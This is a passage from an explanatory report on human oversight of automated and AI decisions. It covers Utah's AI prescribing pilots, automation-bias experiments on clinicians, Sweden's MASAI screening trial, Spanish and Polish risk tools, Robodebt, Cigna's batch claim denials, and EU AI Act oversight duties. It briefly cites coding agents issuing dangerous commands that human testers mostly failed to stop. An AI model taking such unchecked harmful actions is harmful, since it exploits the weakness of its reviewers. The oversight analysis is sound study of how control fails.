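In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also said board members should have raised the matter in a public meeting.

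The state's reply was a good reason not to stop the first stage. But the board worried about the AI authorising renewals on its own, and a physician's approval in the first stage can't make the third stage safe. The state did invite the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals, and it included board members in developing the Nolla pilot.

The American Medical Association objects that the AI lacks the full clinical context and the accountability to decide on renewals by itself, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Drug Topics (2026) reports a more specific objection, that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure and the AI can't. This matters because the renewal list contains many blood-pressure drugs. A patient can feel well even when the dose isn't controlling their blood pressure, so a questionnaire wouldn't reveal the problem.

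But doctors also often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the pilot with this ordinary practice when considering whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. Ordinary practice is a reasonable standard for the AI, but a patient's own doctor may remember them or have last year's blood tests on file, so a fair comparison includes what that doctor would know.

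It is also unclear whether Utah has the power to approve these pilots. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) examines the role of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether its AI is a device that needed FDA review before the launch. Dinsmore reports that the FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and said the issue was outside its remit.

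### What an agreement rate measures

Both pilots judge the AI largely by how often physicians agree with it. This is a good measure only if physicians reliably notice the AI's mistakes. If they miss mistakes, the agreement rate rises, and the AI can be given more autonomy as a result.

Suppose an AI chooses the right treatment for 92 patients in 100, and a physician approves all 92 but objects to only three of the eight mistakes. The agreement rate is 97 per cent, which would meet Nolla's target. A physician who caught all eight mistakes would agree with the AI only 92 per cent of the time, and the AI would miss the target. Nolla's use of two physicians in the first stage should help, but only to the extent that they miss different mistakes.

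Agreement can also look high because it is measured loosely. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent of cases, but on the most likely diagnosis in only 81 per cent. Many illnesses share a treatment, so a wrong diagnosis may do no harm, but for some patients it will matter later.

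The AI may be right when it disagrees with a physician. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses preferred the AI's in 36 per cent of them. Under an agreement target, every disagreement counts as an AI error, so the target could penalise an AI that was better than the physicians reviewing it.

In the last stage, even perfect reviewers would miss most errors because they check only a sample. If ten of a month's 1,000 renewals are wrong, a 10 per cent sample will contain one of them on average, and in about a third of months it will contain none. Sampling can reveal that an AI has become much worse, but it protects few individual patients. The first stage has the opposite problem, since 100 patients are too few to reveal rare harms.

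### Doctors given wrong advice

Several experiments have measured how often clinicians notice wrong advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups of 22. All had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group got the suggestions unaltered, while the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

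Physicians given the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given the faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 21. The second group's average includes three cases with good suggestions. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, it must have scored about 28 points lower on the three faulty ones.

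The training clearly didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because both groups received it. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence on whether experience protects physicians, and they diagnosed written cases rather than patients they could examine.

A German experiment on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, had already found that experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

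| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when the "AI" was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were about equally accurate when the advice was right, so nobody could have identified the better reviewers from those cases alone. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, did about twice as well as the others but still made mistakes more than half the time. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because it may be one step off on the scale and lead to the same follow-up.

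Experience seems to matter less in some other work. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested 140 radiologists on chest X-rays. Years of experience didn't reliably predict whether the AI would help or mislead a radiologist. A clinic that wants good reviewers would therefore do better to test candidates than to choose by seniority.

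Showing clinicians how the AI reached its answer doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could easily have been due to chance. The highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians not to trust the model.

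We can't apply these percentages directly to Utah, because the researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make, and choosing a cream for mild acne is easier than diagnosing respiratory failure. But a physician who sees the AI's choice first will tend to agree with it more than one who decides alone, so the pilots' agreement rates probably make the AI look better than it is. Utah could measure this effect by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

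### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Staged autonomy also assumes that physicians stay skilled enough to review the AI. Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they no longer use. The best-known evidence for this in medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by drawing a box on the live video around anything suspicious.

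In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, doctors then used the AI for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

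| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suggest that constant exposure to the AI had made them less attentive and less motivated when working without it. A possible mechanism comes from an earlier eye-tracking study, in which Troya and colleagues (2022) found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when an AI was marking growths for them.

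But the study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who kept working without AI over the same months. A heavier workload is another possible cause, as the computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out when the study appeared. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, an increase of 74 per cent, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The second period also included Poland's Omicron wave of COVID-19, which could have affected who came for an examination. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but other differences between the two periods could still have affected the result.

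The figures for examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, yet the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had before they started using it. Either they lost so much skill in three months that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas or were examined in worse conditions. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

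Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. If the effect is real, it may reflect reduced attention more than lost skill, and might go away after a few weeks without the AI. To find out, researchers could introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres first, use the rest as a comparison group, and follow the same doctors for a year or more.

Utah could develop a similar problem for a different reason. Nolla's medical adviser hopes that the AI will free dermatologists to concentrate on melanoma. But once the AI handles routine acne, the physicians who check its monthly sample may treat few routine cases themselves. Nobody has measured whether that would make them worse at spotting a bad prescription.

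### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden, led from Lund University, is much more encouraging. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard arrangement or to one in which an AI risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read the scan. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

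Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a woman's clear screening result and her next scheduled screening, so the number of interval cancers indicates how many cancers screening missed.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
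|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers and needed 44 per cent fewer readings. The share of cancers it caught rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent while the false-alarm rate stayed almost the same, so the radiologists hadn't simply become more suspicious.

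Interval cancers fell by 12 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly met that standard.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, but others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers are more likely to be harmless. If the AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, women in that group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

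This division of labour worked partly because the AI couldn't clear anyone alone. If it gave a low score to a scan that showed cancer, the scan still got one human reading instead of two. Sweden already required two readings of every mammogram, including many that were obviously normal, so it could cut work without removing the only human check. The AI's staffing decisions also took effect without human approval, which left the radiologists to do what they were trained for. They still read thousands of scans, so they stayed in practice.

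Breast screening is unusually well suited to this. The images are standardised, the task is the same for every scan, and cancers diagnosed between screenings reveal many of the mistakes within two years. The radiologists had time to examine the images, and a woman with a suspicious scan has further tests before anyone treats her.

The trial is compatible with the German experiment, in which radiologists often followed wrong ratings. The Swedish radiologists could also see the AI's score, and some may have looked less carefully at scans with low scores. But the AI was right often enough that screening didn't get worse overall. Another system, or the same one with unfamiliar X-ray machines, might be wrong more often. The trial took place in one country with one company's software, and its results don't show how much of the benefit came from assigning readers and how much from marking suspicious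 areas.

In its final stage, Doctronic's AI would handle most prescription renewals without a physician, whereas the Swedish AI only removed a second radiologist. Doctronic's pilot also has no comparison group, so Utah will learn how often physicians agree with the AI and how many problems people report, but not whether patients do better or worse than those who go to a doctor. The state could find out by randomly assigning volunteers to the AI or an ordinary clinic and comparing their blood pressure six months later.

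## Officials and insurers who sign off algorithmic decisions

Physicians in Utah's pilots approve each prescription only until the AI has built a track record, but in many public offices and insurance companies, human sign-off is a permanent step. Software scores a person or recommends an outcome, and an employee signs the decision on parole, police protection, job training or a medical bill. That signature can determine which legal protections apply.

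### Why the signature matters

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may not base these solely on automated processing unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats this rule as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

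The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. Judges in Catalonia, for example, consider that the prison administration decides about inmates, even though staff consult a risk score. The law professor Alejandro Huergo says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the article has "a big hole" for such cases.

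The Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA said this was a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges feared companies could otherwise get round Article 22 by splitting the work. The agency would only be preparing a decision, and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had reached its score.

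After this ruling, a signature is no longer enough to show that a person made the decision. How often the people who sign depart from the score also matters, though the court didn't say how often they must do so. In February 2025 the court added that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states then dropped the change.

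Since 5 February 2026, Britain has generally allowed solely automated decisions as long as organisations provide safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Draft guidance from the data-protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that a reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody reviews the decisions in between. By that standard, the last stage of Utah's prescribing pilots would be solely automated.

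One advantage of the British approach is that an organisation allowed to automate decisions openly has less reason to pay someone to click "approve". But the person affected may then have to ask for a human review after the decision, and many people won't ask for one.

### How often officials overrule the score

The Catalan prison tool RisCanvi estimates, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Its full version uses 43 risk factors, and the result informs decisions on prison leave and parole. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the staff who validate the result agree with the software in at least 95 per cent of cases. Telos, a Spanish magazine, cites a newspaper report that staff had contradicted it in 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009.

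Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. The score helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can raise it by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Officials were still giving that figure a decade later. An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concluded that police were leaving the decision to the algorithm. Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That criticism is fair for some of the audit's findings, but it doesn't affect the 95 per cent figure, which officials report themselves.

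In Poland, clerks at job centres changed the result even less often. From 2014 a program sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 pieces of information, and the group determined what help they could apply for. The program put about 30 per cent in the third group, which in practice got very little help. Clerks could refuse the program's choice, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider each case, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, which took less explaining if they had accepted the program's choice.

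These low rates don't prove rubber-stamping, though they look like it. Two offices could each handle 1,000 cases and overrule the software 30 times. In the first, the software makes 30 mistakes and the staff correct them all. In the second, it makes 200 mistakes, and the staff correct 30 and approve the other 170. Both offices have an override rate of 3 per cent, but the first has a catch rate of 100 per cent and the second only 15 per cent.

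Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, checked RisCanvi's predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent returned to prison for a new crime within five years. The predictions were correct for 71.5 per cent of the whole group, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 71 per cent. RisCanvi missed 84 per cent of those who did reoffend.

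So RisCanvi's accuracy can't fully explain why staff agreed with it so often, but they may not have been able to do better themselves. Castillo's earlier research, summarised on the researcher's page at a Catalan research institute, found the tool about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If nobody can tell which inmates will reoffend, a conscientious official may have no good reason to overrule the score.

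Singh and Castillo also built 78 alternative models that performed about equally well in training. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of the people in the test. A prison service could use disagreement among such models to show staff which cases are close calls, and give them more time for those.

The override rate can also understate how much influence staff have. Two prison staff interviewed for *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023) said that people sometimes word the evidence so that a risk factor is more likely to get the rating they want. A psychologist who does this changes the result without overriding the software. The interviews also suggest that the final check is weaker than it should be. The manual requires a team to discuss the ratings, but nearly everyone interviewed said that one validator reviews them alone, usually for lack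 of time.

VioGén's errors can be fatal. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that in 55 of 98 killings examined in a judicial review, the software had rated the woman's risk negligible or low. The scores may still be useful, because women with low ratings made up 56 per cent of those deaths but about 85 per cent of active cases in late 2024, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). But an officer who accepts every low score will miss many of the women in most danger. In January 2025 Spain announced a new version that can no longer rate anyone as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information.

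### When the score was wrong by accident

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced wrong scores and so accidentally tested whether staff would notice them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate.

In August 2016 the county gave staff a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. A fault sometimes made the tool read parts of a family's record as zero, so staff saw the wrong score, though most of the errors were small.

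Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports marked mandatory, and 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the score shown was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Among the families investigated in this range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which supported the staff's decisions.

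This is much better than the one dangerous command in seven that the coding testers stopped, though the two results aren't directly comparable. A wrongly marked report might still have deserved an investigation, and staff investigated about 45 per cent of all reports anyway. Outside the highest scores, they also showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

The hotline staff had several things that most reviewers in the earlier cases lacked. They heard or read the original report, and they could look up the family's records in a separate system that the fault hadn't affected. The "mandatory" label made refusal harder but still possible, and they refused a third of the time. They had also done the job before the tool was introduced, so they knew how to judge a report without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these mattered most, and they ask whether people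 hired later would do as well.

Staff did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports it would have marked mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. The total number of investigations hardly changed, but more of them led to services.

Frequent overrides can be a sign of bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice to judges, likewise suggests that bias may explain some departures from recommended sentences. An agency therefore has to check which scores its staff override, as well as how many.

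### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the mistake was in the policy itself. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The records showed annual earnings, but benefits depended on fortnightly earnings. When someone didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

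Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system counts $1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and sends her a bill.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated a selection of mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme removed most of that work and left people to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. At its peak, the government was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and a clerk who checked the arithmetic in one of them would have found it correct.

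Several people saw the problem. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that the averaging was inconsistent with the law. In early 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned the head of the department running the scheme that it was raising false debts. The same year, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, which kept the cases out of the higher courts, and it didn't apply his rulings to anyone else.

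None of these people could end the scheme. The lawyers could only advise, Taylor could only complain, and Carney could only decide the case in front of him. The ministers and senior officials who proposed the scheme could have stopped it in early 2015, when they already had the lawyers' warning. But it was expected to save more than a billion dollars, and according to the proposal that went to cabinet, no change in the law was necessary. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and concluded that the proposal had misled cabinet.

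The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

A human check on each debt would have helped, because an official with the woman's payslips would have seen that she owed nothing. But these checks wouldn't have made the scheme lawful. That required someone with authority over the whole programme to act on the legal advice.

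### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

American health insurers often need a doctor to decide that care is medically unnecessary before they can refuse to pay for it on those grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the insurer Cigna obtained those decisions. Its software compared the code for a test or treatment with the codes for the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing wasn't on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the software sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. The doctors could sign denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said they didn't open the patients' files.

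Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. By comparison, the Israeli officers described target checks that took 20 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and covered common, low-cost procedures. Cigna also said that the review took place after treatment, so it didn't stop anyone from getting care, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster.

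This reply is partly reasonable. Matching two codes may not require a doctor, and applying a correct rule quickly doesn't make it wrong. But if a doctor isn't needed, the doctor's signature adds only the appearance of a medical decision. A patient with an unusual reason for a test needs someone to read the file, and patients who have already had the test may have to pay for it themselves.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action by patients against Cigna to continue, including claims based on plan terms that left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had let contract claims proceed against UnitedHealth, which had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs in that case allege that an algorithm effectively decided when to stop paying for older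 patients' care after a hospital stay. Neither ruling decided whether the insurer had broken the law.

Several states now have laws on who may refuse a claim. Since January 2025, California has required that a physician or another qualified clinician make any denial based on medical necessity. It also requires AI tools to account for the patient's own circumstances. Arizona's law, in effect since mid-2026, goes further by requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making these denials, even in part.

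Arizona's wording seems to rule out signing in batches, but to enforce it, a regulator would need records of what the doctor opened and for how long. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide the oversight required. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as judging how good a recommendation is and overruling the bad ones. But the requirement reassures everyone, so an agency can adopt a tool that would be unacceptable on its own because an employee is supposed to catch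 its mistakes. The employee who signed is then blamed for the mistakes that get through.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

The best reply is that staff in Allegheny County did catch some of the tool's mistakes, all of which a fully automated hotline would have acted on. A caller may mention something that no database contains, which the software cannot take into account. Dropping the requirement for a human decision would also replace a protection that people can enforce now with an institutional review that their government may never set up. Patients suing Cigna, for example, can at least point to a promise that a doctor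 would decide.

This reply works better against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms than against the claim that requiring oversight legitimises bad ones. Allegheny's staff had their own information, experience and permission to disagree, but an agency can write "a human makes the final decision" into its rules without providing any of these. Green's proposal would require the agency to prove that its oversight works. Allegheny could have tried to do so, but Poland's labour ministry would have struggled. Polish clerks could refuse any single result, but this had almost no effect on the system. It ended after the state audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and the constitutional court ruled in 2018 that the government had set it up improperly.

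## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR focuses largely on whether a person made the decision, while the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, focuses more on whether that person could have noticed and corrected a mistake. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and an organisation that uses it must assign suitable people to do so. As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet.

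### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first covers uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, credit and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The second covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

Most coding agents fall outside both groups, and the Act doesn't cover military systems. Cars come under separate vehicle laws, and the EU plans to add matching requirements to those laws.

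An employer can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having someone approve the system's output. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

The duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities.

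Some systems will remain exempt after the December 2027 deadline. A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a hiring tool before then can keep selling the same tool without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It's unclear whether replacing the language model inside an AI agent would count as such a change.

Until then, the closest duty that applies to everyone concerns "AI literacy", and the same amendment weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

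### The five abilities in Article 14

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must enable the people who oversee a system to do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much. The article names this tendency as automation bias.
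3. Interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 62 is a probability or a ranking.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

The fifth ability combines a kill switch with a safe fallback. For example, stopping a surgical robot would be unsafe if it froze with an instrument inside the patient.

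The second is the oddest because it requires awareness rather than better decisions. The physicians in Pakistan who had AI training presumably knew that ChatGPT could mislead them, but wrong suggestions still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on the supplier and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. It is easier for a regulator to check that a warning appears on the screen than to check whether the reviewer still has it in mind later in the day.

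Article 14 generally allows a human on the loop, rather than in the loop, to oversee the system, as long as they can do so effectively. Oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a more autonomous system may need stronger ones.

### Two people to confirm a face

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a name. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

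If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph of two similar men will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would be higher. Requiring them to verify matches "separately" should at least stop the second reviewer from approving the first's decision without checking it. Requiring both to agree also loses up to 19 per cent of correct matches if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them.

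The two-person rule has a large exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the most obvious uses of the technology. Police still generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, and they can't make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on a match.

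### The supplier's duty and the user's duty

The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Article 14 is mainly about the provider, who must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The deployer's duties are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets them out:

- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
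- Use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works.
- Suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.
- Keep its automatic logs for at least six months.
- Tell workers when the employer uses such a system on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

This division makes sense because a software vendor can't hire the customer's staff and the customer usually can't redesign the software. But oversight can fail even if both formally meet their duties. A vendor might test its screen with recruiters who spend 10 minutes on each application, then sell it to an employer whose recruiters have 20 seconds. Article 26 requires the employer to provide "necessary support" but doesn't specify how much time that includes, and it leaves the employer free to organise its own resources.

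The vendor could do a lot to close this gap by stating a maximum workload in its instructions. The employer has to follow those instructions, so a regulator would then have a number to check. Vendors may be reluctant to set a maximum, because a tool that needs ten minutes of human attention per applicant is harder to sell.

### An agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. Its AI agent reads them, emails rejections to 1,800 people and passes the other 200 to a recruiter. The EU AI Act classifies the agent as high-risk because it screens job applicants.

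If 5 per cent of the rejections are wrong, 90 people have lost a fair chance at a job. A recruiter who reads only the 200 remaining applications will not see theirs, however competent and alert she is, so she cannot use her power to reverse those rejections.

Spending three minutes on each rejected application would take 90 hours, which would remove much of the reason for buying the agent. The vendor could instead make the agent hold each rejection for two days before sending it, so that the recruiter could read the applications close to the cut-off and a random sample of 100 others. If the error rate were the same across all rejections, the sample would contain about five mistakes, which would be enough for the recruiter to notice a problem but not to find most of the people affected.

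The two companies could keep several kinds of evidence that they comply:

| Required ability | Possible evidence | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Error rates for different jobs and applicants, such as people with career breaks or foreign degrees; training records | How well the recruiter must understand the agent |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training; some applications that recruiters judge before seeing the agent's score | Whether awareness has to improve decisions |
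| Interpret the output | A test in which recruiters explain what sample scores mean | What share they must get right |
| Disregard or reverse it | The two-day hold; logs of which files recruiters opened, for how long, and what they changed | How many rejections someone must read, and how carefully |
| Stop the system | A drill in which the agent stops sending emails without losing any applications | How quickly it must stop |

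Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. No single number would suit both a surgical robot and a CV sorter. But a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what words such as "effectively" and "necessary" require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily address this requirement. An inspector can test a brake by itself, whereas the quality of oversight depends on the software, the person and the working conditions. Researchers can measure a reviewer's performance, but the Act doesn't explicitly require companies to do so.

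### The Commission's own experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, ran a large experiment on hiring and lending to test whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

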